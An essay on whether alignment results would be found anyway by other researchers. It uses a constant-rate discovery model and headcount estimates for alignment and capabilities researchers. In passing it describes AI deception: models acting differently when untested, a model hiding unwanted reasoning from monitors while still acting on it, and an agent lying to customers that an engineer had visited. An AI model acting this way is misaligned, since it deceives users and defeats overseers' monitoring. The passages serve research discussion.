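# Counting capabilities researchers as potential discoverers of alignment results

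## What it means for an alignment result to be found anyway

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and to work out when those systems will not. Far more people work on making the same systems more capable. The two groups share methods and often employers, so either can produce findings that help with alignment. This makes it hard to judge how much difference any one alignment researcher made, since someone else might have found the same thing a little later.

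Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. In the common recipe, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to write answers that the second scores highly. If the team that published this method had not existed, another alignment group might have found it, perhaps within a year. An engineer who wanted a chatbot to follow instructions and had no particular interest in alignment might also have found it. Or the idea might have gone unnoticed for a decade.

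### Alignment research and capabilities research

An alignment result is a finding, method or proof that helps make an AI system do what its developers or users intend, or shows when it will not. Examples include an experimental finding about whether a model behaves differently when it has clues that nobody is testing it, and a method for supervising a model on work too difficult for people to check unaided. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, cheaper or more useful, for example by designing a network that reaches the same accuracy with less computation or compressing a trained model to run on a phone.

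Researchers are classed as alignment or capabilities researchers by their main work, whoever employs them, and results are classed by what they do. A capabilities researcher can therefore find an alignment result without changing jobs, and some results count as both alignment and capabilities. RLHF, for example, brings a model's behaviour closer to what people ask for, which also makes the model a better product.

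*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a forum comment, describes it as plausible that AI companies would align their models anyway on tasks that humans can evaluate, because they need to do so to get useful work out of them. The comment says this is apparently a fairly common view among alignment researchers. That is an impression without a survey behind it, and the view covers only tasks that people can check.

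### Late and never

*'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) revisits replaceability, one of the founding arguments of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The argument was that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but her real impact is smaller because someone else would probably have done the operations if she had turned down the job. By 2015 the organisation gave this argument less weight, partly because skilled jobs often stay empty when no suitable substitute is available.

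Research results are probably further still from the surgeon's case. A hospital with an empty post advertises it, whereas nobody can advertise for the discoverer of a method that nobody has thought of. (A famous open problem comes closer to a vacancy, since everyone in the field knows that it needs filling.)

The replaceability of a research result is the probability that someone else would have found it by a stated date if its discoverer had not. Without the date, the probability means very little.

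Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed the calculus in the seventeenth century, and the modern consensus is that neither took it from the other. Sociologists of science call this kind of independent discovery a multiple. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the case to criticise a common measure of impact, the value of the world with a person in it minus the value of the world without them. Either man would have invented the calculus without the other, so this measure gives each of them zero impact, although the calculus was worth a great deal. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint product among its contributors, which gives each man half of the value.

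As a way of sharing credit, that seems fair. But someone who wants to know how the world would have differed without Newton needs the subtraction, and the zero is right only if everyone else would have got the calculus at the same time without him. Newton began his version in 1666, but Leibniz published first. Without Newton, mathematicians would have had a published calculus on the same date, while without Leibniz they would have had to wait until Newton published. The two men's impacts therefore differ only by the length of that delay, which Sempere's example leaves out.

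Natural selection might have taken much longer to arrive without Charles Darwin, even though the world learned of it from both him and Alfred Russel Wallace in 1858. Prospect's *What if...Darwin had been lost overboard?* (2013) argues that it would have arrived only later in the century. It notes that Wallace did not return from the Far East until 1862 and was unlikely to publish a full-length book before about 1870, that his 1858 paper had little impact even alongside an extract from Darwin, and that he may not have grasped that selection acts on individuals. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *If Not Darwin, Who?* (2016), imagined history without either man and struggled to name anyone who could have replaced them. James Lennox, a historian of Darwinian theory, told him that a very different theory of evolution might equally well have won.

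Nobody can check guesses like these, and they depend on what counts as "the same result". Many Victorians believed that species change, so Darwin would have been easy to replace if he had contributed only that idea. But perhaps only he argued, by analogy with animal breeding, that selection acts on individuals. Similarly, many people could have thought of training a model on people's preferences somehow, but RLHF's specific method, which uses a second model to predict those preferences, is a narrower result. Anyone estimating replaceability has to settle on a description of the result first, because a vaguer description always gives a higher estimate.

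Saying that a result would be found anyway also requires saying by when, and for alignment the natural date is when developers need the result. A method for catching a model that conceals its intentions does most of its good before anyone deploys a model able to do that. If it is found two years afterwards, it may be worth much less, or in the worst case nothing. Other results are less sensitive to timing. If a method that makes assistants somewhat more reliable is found two years late, two years of benefit are lost, but the method is then as useful as it would have been. Even so, the delay can also hold up later work that builds on the method.

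### A constant rate

The simplest model of all this has one number in it. Suppose that everyone other than the discoverer, taken together, finds the result at a constant total rate λ per year. The rate of discovery is the chance per year that a person or group finds a given result that is still unfound. Cut a period of T years into many short slices. In each slice the chance that nobody finds the result is a little under one, and multiplying all the slices together gives exp(−λT). The chance that somebody finds it within T years is therefore

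1 − exp(−λT),

and the average wait is 1/λ.

With λ = 0.03 per year, the chance of discovery within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. Within two years it is 6%. The chance reaches one half after 23 years, but a few very long waits raise the average wait to 33 years.

Someone who says that a result would have been found eventually claims only that λ is above zero. In the formula, the chance of discovery approaches 1 as T grows for every such λ. This is true at λ = 0.03 and also at λ = 0.0003, where the average wait is more than three thousand years.

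If λ is constant and known, and nobody else had found RLHF by the time it was published, the expected further wait for a substitute is 1/λ, however long others had already been searching. In practice λ is always uncertain, so a long stretch in which nobody else succeeds is evidence that λ is low, which makes the expected wait longer.

A figure like 0.03 might come from how often scientists beat each other to a result, which the economist Matt Clancy examines in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% had already been beaten to a result on their current project, or about 2.5% per project if people are on average halfway through. In structural biology, where researchers deposit finished protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Clancy then supposes that a project takes a year and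 that the same 2–3% chance of discovery would continue every year if the first team dropped out. On those assumptions, the probability that a result is still unfound after twenty years is 54–67%. If a project takes two years, it is 74–82%.

These numbers are rough, and Clancy lists ways they could mislead. The yearly chance of discovery might rise as the surrounding knowledge fills in, or fall as a field moves on. Results that people recognise beforehand as important also draw more searchers. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability that a result is still unfound after twenty years drops to 12%. Patent data, however, suggest that independent discovery is rarer. Clancy counts 1,329 disputes over who invented first against some 6.3 million applications, a rate of about 0.02% even if every dispute was a true case of independent invention.

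Nobody can observe replaceability directly, because once a result is public, the people best able to rediscover it read about it and stop looking. The nearest thing to an experiment comes from periods when politics kept scientists apart. Clancy describes Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. This is one anecdote, but it shows a solvable problem staying unsolved for two decades in a large, well-funded community.

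Li, Lin and Wu (2025) have stronger evidence that a single λ does not fit every discovery. If all discoveries had the same rate, and the people searching for them worked independently, the number of times each was made would follow a Poisson distribution, in which high counts are very rare. *Is Science Inevitable?* examines 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work and stopped citing the old. It treats papers that displaced the same predecessor as a set of multiples. The set sizes had a long tail, with a few very large sets, and the same pattern appeared in two historical lists of multiples and in the protein data.

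Their grouping is loose because two papers can displace the same predecessor without reaching the same result, so the citation data probably overstate how often true multiples happen. The long tail is harder to dismiss, since it also appears in data sets that do not depend on citations. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, and that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when they come. For anyone with a deadline, though, the timing matters most.

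Because rates are unequal, plugging a best guess for λ into the formula makes results look more replaceable than they are. Suppose someone thinks λ for some alignment result is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.3. Putting the average rate, 0.155, into the formula gives a 79% chance of discovery in ten years. The correct figure is 52%, the average of the chances under each rate (10% and 95%).

### Whose rates go into the sum

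So far λ has been a single number for everyone else, but it is a sum over people. Economists have long used this property in models of patent races, where several firms pursue one invention. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, gave each firm a random completion date with a constant rate. If the firms' luck is independent, the first completion also has a constant rate, equal to the sum of their rates. Adding firms therefore always brings the expected date forward, even though each firm in Loury's model spends less as the number of rivals grows.

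Hunt (2001), in *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, defines the rate a firm faces from its rivals as the sum of every other firm's rate. A discoverer's replaceability depends on the same sum. In Hunt's model, a firm's chance of winning the race is its own rate divided by the total. So when a team finds a result first, that is some evidence that it held a large share of the total rate, and that the others' combined rate is smaller than a headcount would suggest.

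The remainder depends on who counts as a searcher. In an invented example, 1,000 alignment researchers each have a rate of 0.00003 per year for finding some result. Together they make λ = 0.03, which gives a 26% chance that the result turns up within ten years. Counting 10,000 capabilities researchers as searchers for the same result, each at the same rate, raises λ to 0.33 and the ten-year chance to 96%, and cuts the average wait from 33 years to three. If developers need the result within three years, the chance of having it by then rises from 9% to 63%.

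There are three ways to count potential discoverers. The narrow count includes only alignment researchers. The full count includes every machine-learning researcher equally. The weighted count includes each person in proportion to their rate of discovery for the result in question. If each capabilities researcher in the example had a hundredth of an alignment researcher's rate, all 10,000 of them would add as much as 100 alignment researchers, and the ten-year chance would be 28%. The same person's weight can differ between results. An engineer building a chat product may deserve nearly full weight for RLHF and almost none for a proof about when a model will deceive its overseers.

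## How many people work in each field

Machine learning has no register of its researchers, so every headcount is an estimate, and the estimates differ mostly in whom they include. The alignment field is small enough that one person can list its organisations and guess the size of each. Nobody has done this for capabilities research, where the popular figures come from conference attendance and guesswork.

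### The list of alignment organisations

The most detailed public count of the alignment field dates from September 2025. It includes 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety at 68 active organisations, where two people who each work half-time count as one FTE. Technical AI safety covers alignment research and some neighbouring work, such as defending models against attackers. The count's total of about 1,100 FTEs also includes about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, who are not looking for alignment results.

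Its author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then made an intuitive guess at the number of people in each after checking the team page on its website, LinkedIn and recent publications. Most entries are small, and many university groups have ten people or fewer. The largest, at 50, is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

In 2022 the same author made a similar estimate of 277 technical researchers, rounded to 300, with a plausible range of 99 to 558. On these figures, the field doubled in three years, growing 26% a year. A curve the author fitted to 2010 through 2025 gives 21% a year.

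Neither growth rate is reliable. The curve uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This overstates the early size of the field and understates its growth since then. Someone who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on the problem then, compared with about 50 in the model. The comparison of 2022 with 2025 overstates growth, because some of the organisations added to the later list already existed in 2022.

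A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group in Berkeley, objected that the list counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out plenty of academics who work on safety elsewhere. The researcher also put the Berkeley centre at about 18 technical FTEs, against 10 on the list. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, against 30 on the list. The list also overcounts in places, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, and Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another.

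Chinese groups are the most obvious gap. The technical list has only one, a ten-person team at Peking University. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research publications, finds far more Chinese work, although it defines AI safety much more broadly. In its *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024, Tsinghua University has 588 articles, second in the world after Carnegie Mellon's 646, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is third. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of all the articles. Even if only a small part of that work is about alignment, ten people is too low a count for China.

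It is hard to say how much to add for all this. The estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 people in the 2022 count to over 100 in the 2025 count. One reader inferred that each new edition includes people whom earlier ones missed, and that the present figure may therefore be 50 to 100% too low. But part of the rise came from assuming that organisations had their present size in earlier years, which weakens the inference.

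A stricter count would instead exclude some people on the list. Evaluation groups, which test models, account for 100 of the 620 FTEs, AI security firms for 21 and a forecasting group for 5. The evaluators are hard to classify because the same team may test whether a model deceives its overseers, which produces an alignment result, and whether it can write malware, which measures capability. Removing all these groups and the smaller of the two rows for Apart Research leaves about 480 FTEs.

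### Inside the large labs

Definitions affect the counts most at the companies that build the leading models. The 2025 list gives OpenAI 15 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40, a total of 85. It includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), though its author conceded that many other staff might work on safety some of the time.

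Six months later, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published her own count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, called it a rough estimate and wrote that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The figures here come second-hand from Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, which reports that roughly 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff, or 3.4%. The summary also objects that nobody has defined what the total measures. Until someone publishes the breakdown, 373 is best treated as a sign of scale.

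The partial breakdown in the summary gives OpenAI about 200 of the 373 people and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2025 list has 70 for those two companies. Most of the disagreement is therefore about OpenAI, where one count is 13 times the other. Hiring over six months cannot explain a gap of that size. The larger figure probably includes people who stop ChatGPT from producing harmful content or catch users misusing it, whatever OpenAI's reasons for employing them.

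Earlier figures for OpenAI vary in the same way. In 2023, the company had about 400 people, of whom about seven worked on scalable alignment, which means aligning systems too capable for people to supervise directly. The 2022 count was 20 alignment researchers at OpenAI, with a range from 5 to 50. These teams can also shrink quickly. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left.

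Replacing the list's 85 lab researchers with Olson's 373 raises the total from 620 to about 900. Adding a modest allowance for academics and Chinese groups brings it to about 1,000. This seems a fair middle estimate for alignment researchers, though it depends on a loosely defined number.

### Where the 100,000 comes from

People who write about the size of the alignment field often compare it with 30,000 to 100,000 capabilities researchers. Both figures appear in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He noted that 30,000 people had attended the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and reasoned that 100,000 or more plausibly worked on machine learning in total. He used the 2022 count of 300 alignment researchers, which he called generous, and put the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers at roughly 300 to 1.

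Aschenbrenner's figure of 30,000 does not match the conference's own records. ICML (2026) lists 8,863 attendees for 2021, less than a third of that number, when the event was fully online. It lists 10,806 for 2020 and 6,483 for the last in-person meeting before the pandemic. Aschenbrenner's figure probably comes from the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, which shows a spike in ICML attendance in 2021. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which republishes the AI Index series, attributes the spike to the virtual format and warns that online attendance is hard to measure.

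The 100,000 figure predates Aschenbrenner's essay. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, mentioned more than 100,000 capabilities researchers in a 2022 Twitter thread, which he later said he had written off the top of his head. Neither he nor Aschenbrenner separated people who make AI more capable from everyone else in machine learning. In the 2022 count of the alignment field, the author objected to this and thought the true number was far lower, because only people who push the state of the art forward should count as capabilities researchers.

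### Working back from papers

Conference submissions are another way to estimate the headcount. NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, received 21,575 submissions to its main programme in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML grew faster, from 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, to 24,661 in 2026. ICLR, the third large conference, received 19,797 in 2026, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by a user called root (2025). Together, the three conferences received about 66,000 submissions in their latest rounds.

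To estimate the number of people from the number of papers, suppose the average paper has five authors and the average author has two papers in the count, so each paper represents 2.5 people. Suppose also that half of the submissions are papers already rejected by another of the three conferences. The 66,000 submissions would then represent about 82,000 people, and the 12,249 papers the three conferences accepted in 2025 would represent about 31,000.

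These assumptions are guesses, and if the average author had four papers instead of two, both results would halve. But the familiar range looks reasonable as a count of people who write machine-learning papers. About 30,000 people get a paper into a leading conference in a given year, and perhaps 100,000 submit to one or publish elsewhere. Most of them would not call themselves capabilities researchers, and some work on safety.

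Estimates of how many people work on safety depend on which papers are counted. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a model to identify these articles and used a very broad definition of safety, which raises the 2% figure, but the figure leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

The newer ETO data, for 2019 to 2024, imply a slightly higher share for safety, a little under 3%. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research, so there are about two million articles in all.

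The share of AI safety papers is higher at the leading conferences and has risen quickly. A 2026 project used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 as AI safety. These made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% at the two 2026 conferences it covered. The project put fairness and truthfulness in separate categories, so the higher share does not come from a wider definition than ETO's. Safety probably makes up a larger share of work at the leading conferences than in AI research as a whole, where much of the work applies existing methods to other subjects.

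The share of papers in each field is a poor guide to how staff are divided between fields at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. These labs rarely publish research that would improve their best models, but many still publish safety work. A lab could therefore publish mostly safety papers while employing few safety researchers.

For anyone using the narrow count, it matters more who wrote the conference papers. The same project searched the papers' full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 from 2026. The project estimates that its search misses about a tenth of the links. Even after correcting for that, more than four in five of the 2026 safety papers come from people whom a list of safety organisations would probably leave out.

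Some of these people work only on alignment, at ordinary universities. Others wrote one paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules and then moved on. If all of them count, and we again guess 2.5 people per paper, the 999 safety papers of 2026 represent about 2,500 people. That leaves out people at safety organisations who publish elsewhere. There must be many of them, since the project found only nine papers in seven years on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Including them suggests a high estimate of about 3,000, although the number of full-time equivalents would be smaller.

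### Who drops out of a stricter count

A stricter definition of a capabilities researcher first excludes engineers and scientists who apply AI. Someone who trains a network to read X-rays uses machine learning without making AI systems in general more capable, and medicine alone accounts for about a tenth of the AI literature. The AI companies also employ many people in a similar position. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI counted job advertisements in March 2026 and found that jobs helping customers to adopt AI made up 11% of openings at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI.

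Students are harder to classify. A doctoral student who spends four years making training cheaper is a capabilities researcher by any sensible definition. A master's student who submits a course project to a workshop probably isn't, but submission figures count both the same way.

The strictest rule counts only people who can experiment on frontier models. It excludes nearly everyone at universities, who can study downloadable models but cannot train one of comparable size or see how the labs train theirs. The rule suits results such as a change to how a lab trains its largest model, but not proofs, which don't require that access. Anyone who applies it to capabilities researchers should also apply it to alignment researchers, which would exclude most of the academic groups on the 2025 list.

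The four labs in Olson's count have more than 11,000 employees. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. If these proportions held for staff at all four labs, about 1,000 of them would be researchers. That is almost certainly too low. Hiring has grown in sales, so researchers make up a larger share of existing staff than of openings, and some engineers who build training systems may not be counted as researchers. The estimate also excludes all other companies. It is still usable as a lower bound, and it is a hundredth of the number people usually quote.

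### Which field is growing faster

A reader of the 2025 count argued that capabilities research is growing by 30 to 40% a year, against 21% for technical safety. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, a more than threefold increase at Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling of machine-learning papers roughly every two years. If capabilities research kept growing at 35% a year and technical safety at 21%, the ratio of capabilities research to technical safety would double in a little over six years.

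Company headcounts are weak evidence of the number of capabilities researchers, since so much of the hiring is in sales. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and judging by its job advertisements, only a small part of the increase would be researchers. Paper counts are better evidence, though their growth rates differ. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, while papers accepted at the three conferences grew by about 29% a year between 2019 and 2025.

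The number of safety papers at those conferences grew far faster, from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025. Safety organisations may well be growing more slowly than the rest of the field while the number of people who write about safety grows faster. ETO's wider collection shows neither trend clearly. The number of safety articles in it grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but they still made up only about 2% of the total because AI research as a whole was growing too.

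None of these headcounts includes the research work that AI agents now do.

### The ratios

The table shows how many capabilities researchers there are for each alignment researcher. For alignment, the low count is the strict version of the 2025 list, rounded to 500. The middle count is the list with Olson's lab figures and an allowance for missing groups, and the high count includes everyone who writes safety papers. For capabilities, the low count covers research staff at four labs, the middle count covers people with a paper at a leading conference, and the high count covers nearly everyone in machine learning.

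| | Alignment: 500 (low) | Alignment: 1,000 (middle) | Alignment: 3,000 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities: 1,000 (low)** | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Capabilities: 30,000 (middle)** | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| **Capabilities: 100,000 (high)** | 200 | 100 | 33 |

Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1 lies beyond the bottom left corner, because it divides everyone in machine learning by the full-time staff of a small set of organisations. If one paper makes someone a capabilities researcher, one paper should also make someone an alignment researcher, and the ratio is then nearer 33 to 1. The top left corner has the opposite problem, because it compares researchers at four companies with alignment researchers everywhere. If 85 of the roughly 1,000 research staff inside the labs work on alignment, the ratio there is about 11 to 1. The implications of these ratios for replaceability depend on how likely each person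 is to find the result.

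## The case for counting only alignment researchers

Counting only alignment researchers assumes that capabilities researchers never discover alignment results. Hardly anyone defends the narrow count in those terms, but it underlies a common argument for working on AI safety, which is that each newcomer matters more because few people work on it.

### The argument from neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. A single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs about as many. The article concludes that AI risks are severely neglected, "so each additional person working to address them can make a bigger difference". The comparison leaves out the tens of thousands of people in machine learning, and the article gives a reason to discount at least the AI companies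 that employ them, which want to make money and face pressure to move quickly.

The usual explanation for why newcomers do more in a small field is that returns diminish as early arrivals take the best opportunities. In research, taking an opportunity often means finding a result, so the argument depends partly on who else might find it.

The constant-rate model shows how much depends on this. If everyone else has a total rate λ, a newcomer with a small rate r raises the chance of discovery within T years by about

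r × T × exp(−λT).

The last factor is the chance that nobody else finds the result in time. In the earlier invented example, λ was 0.03 without the capabilities researchers and 0.33 with them, so counting them cuts this chance over ten years from 74% to 4%. The same newcomer doing the same work therefore adds about 20 times as much if we count only alignment researchers.

80,000 Hours accounts for outsiders' work when it is being careful. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* separates direct effort, by groups consciously working on a problem, from indirect effort, by people with other aims. For example, few institutes study the causes of ageing, yet most progress on preventing it probably comes from the rest of biomedical research. The framework counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness. It corrects for indirect effort in its solvability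 score, the share of the problem that doubling direct effort would solve, because doubling solves less if outsiders have already tried the promising approaches.

Anyone who quotes the number of alignment researchers and forgets to correct for outsiders' contributions is in effect counting only alignment researchers, and the correction can be large. Suppose that progress rises with the logarithm of total effort, which 80,000 Hours thinks likely, and that outsiders contribute as much to alignment as 1,000 alignment researchers do. Doubling the number of alignment researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 then raises total effort from 2,000 to 3,000, which brings only 58% of the progress it would bring if outsiders contributed nothing.

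*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* makes this criticism of AI safety in particular. It estimates that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as effective altruism, the movement to which 80,000 Hours belongs. Its author was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers. One reply is that every small cause has neighbouring fields, so counting them makes AI safety look worse than other causes only if its neighbours help unusually much. This is a good reply for someone choosing between causes, but it doesn't help someone asking whether a particular result would have been found anyway.

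Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that people use "neglectedness" in several senses. Sometimes it refers to how many people work on a cause, and sometimes it means that you care about the cause much more than the rest of society does. The second sense better supports counting only alignment researchers, because it explains why outsiders would leave a question alone even if there were many of them.

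### Finding what you are looking for

A better argument for counting only alignment researchers is that people usually find a result by asking the question it answers. Most capabilities researchers ask other questions, such as how to make training cheaper. Adding ten thousand of them therefore does little to raise the chance that somebody learns how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions.

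Some alignment researchers look for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, hoping to learn how to make more of them. The shape of the Earth is a good candidate. Greek philosophers had worked out that it was a sphere by the fourth century BC. When Jesuits brought the idea to China in the sixteenth century, they found a long tradition of astronomy in which the Earth was flat and square. By one account, everyone who has ever known that the Earth is round learned it, directly or not, from the Greeks. If that is right, skilled observers elsewhere added nothing to the rate of discovery over two thousand years.

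The weakness in this argument is that researchers outside alignment are so numerous that they could be most of the people asking a question even if very few of them ask it. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 alignment researchers are asking some question, along with 0.5% of the 30,000 outsiders who get a paper into a leading conference each year. That makes 50 alignment researchers and 150 outsiders, so three-quarters of the people asking are outsiders.

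The same reasoning excludes most alignment researchers from the count. A researcher who studies what happens inside a trained network is probably not asking how to get safe work out of a model that is trying to cause harm. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes a similar point about choosing causes, and proposes counting the people who work on a particular solution instead of everyone who works on the problem. Very few conference papers are about AI control, and the pool for a result in that area may be a few dozen people. The argument therefore supports counting whoever asks the question, which for some results gives a smaller number than the narrow count.

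### Whether the community created the questions

Some people would answer that outsiders can ask these questions only because the alignment community wrote them down. This claim centers on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, and spent years warning about AI smarter than people.

One imagined history leaves out Yudkowsky, the people he influenced, and the companies that took their warnings seriously from the start. Language models arrive quietly as office software. A telephone company trains an agent to close as many support tickets as it can, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises and buys a better dashboard. Engineers later compile a list of such failures but treat them as bugs, and nobody concludes that capable systems will generally pursue the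 measure they are given at the expense of its purpose.

Fiction is not evidence, and even this story supports much of the opposing case. By 2026, its researchers are training models on human preferences because that reduces customer complaints, and a few labs are funding work on specifying objectives because misbehaving models cost money. The practical results still arrive, though years late. But no one in the story sees the failures as parts of one general problem.

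Others expect a world without Yudkowsky to look much like ours, with AI progress six months to a year behind and less attention to alignment. Philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, and films covered robot rebellions. 80,000 Hours lists much older warnings. The novelist Samuel Butler speculated in 1863 that machines would surpass humanity, Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect them to take control at some stage, and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines designing better machines.

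So several people arrived at the worry independently, but it led to very little technical research in the decades after Turing. Someone still had to turn it into questions that researchers had a method for answering, such as whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The alignment community has a much better claim to some of those questions than to the worry.

It would be hard to show that nobody else would have posed these questions. Almost everyone who now writes about AI risk has read Yudkowsky or somebody who read him, so there are few independent thinkers to check. Even if the claim is true, it concerns past results more than future ones. Once a question is public, any capabilities researcher can take it up, and the chance that someone else answers it depends on who is interested now.

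### Theory and experiment

A narrower version of the argument applies only to theory. A theorem about very capable agents may hold for many kinds of system, and anyone can use it for free, so no company can keep the benefit to itself. It also does little for current products. Economists expect markets to undersupply goods like this. Work on stopping a chatbot from producing racist text is at the other extreme. Only a few companies sell leading chatbots, and a fix may suit only the model it was made for, so the company that makes the model gets most of the benefit and would probably pay for the fix anyway.

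On this view, people who work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals, are very hard to replace. Someone who makes a chatbot more polite may only be doing work that a company would otherwise have given to its own staff, whom it can then move to capabilities work.

Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, is probably the best example of a theoretical result that nobody else was close to finding. It is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. Someone trained in logic could easily have assumed that no such procedure existed, because it has to handle statements about its own output, such as "this procedure gives this statement a probability below one half". Its inventors drew on older work that treats probabilities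 as betting prices, but nobody doing that work seems to have been close to the result.

The public-goods argument is about companies, though, and universities pay people, such as mathematicians, to produce knowledge that anyone can use. Some theoretical alignment work is also close to existing academic fields. Research on failures among interacting AI systems, for example, overlaps with game theory, where thousands of people work.

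Academics may be staying out of AI safety for reasons other than incentives. *The role of academia in AI safety* suggests that excellent researchers who think the problems are important stay away because the problems are not concrete enough. If so, a theorist who states a problem precisely makes the solution easier for others to find. Only insiders pursue the vague questions, which are also the hardest to answer.

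Some experimental results are hard to replace too. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes work at OpenAI on models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Researchers found that training a model not to think about unwanted actions could make it hide those thoughts and still take the actions. An engineer who wanted the reasoning to look clean would have stopped once it did, so finding this result took someone who suspected that the model might still be misbehaving.

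That suspicion seems to matter more than whether the work is theoretical. The same 80,000 Hours article considers the objection that markets will solve alignment, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that tried to disempower its owner. It replies that an advanced system might hide its goals well enough to look like a good product. Engineers look for a fix when users complain about a failure, but users can't complain about a hidden failure, and the people looking for it are mostly those who already expected it.

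### When outsiders join in

People sometimes find things they were not looking for. Osamu Shimomura wanted to know how a jellyfish makes light, and in the early 1960s he isolated a green fluorescent protein that later let biologists see where other proteins are inside living cells. A count of people looking for a laboratory marker would have left him out. Perhaps nobody else would have discovered the protein for decades, but once biologists wanted such a marker, several laboratories independently tried it at about the same time.

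Similarly, engineers first got models to write out their reasoning step by step because this improved the models' answers, and the written reasoning also gave safety researchers something to monitor.

Outsiders also start working on a question when it becomes attractive. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes much of the field's growth since 2017 to active recruitment and training, which supports the narrow count to some extent, since people did not just join on their own. But it also means the pool of alignment researchers is not fixed. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* expects many academics to enter the field and make academic-style safety research less neglected. The rise in safety papers at the leading conferences, most of them by people outside the known safety organisations, fits that expectation.

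A sudden arrival is easy to put into the constant-rate model. Suppose that only alignment researchers work on a question for five years, at a total rate of 0.03. Then a public failure draws in capabilities researchers and the rate jumps to 0.33. The chance of discovery within ten years is

1 − exp(−0.03 × 5 − 0.33 × 5) = 83%.

Over ten years, counting only alignment researchers gives a 26% chance of discovery, while including capabilities researchers gives 96%, which is much closer to the actual chance. But if developers need the result by the fifth year, the actual chance is only 14%, and counting only alignment researchers gives exactly the right answer.

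Counting only alignment researchers therefore works best for results that developers need before the failures they address become visible. Methods for catching a model that conceals its intentions are the clearest case, because the failure that would attract outsiders may be the one the methods should have prevented. The narrow count also suits theory that is too vague or too remote from current systems for academics to take up. It works poorly for results that visibly improve today's products.

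### What this implies for a single researcher

For results of the right kind, each alignment researcher is hard to replace. If one gives up on a question, probably nobody else will answer it in time. A sensible researcher who believes this will avoid questions that a product team is likely to reach, even interesting ones.

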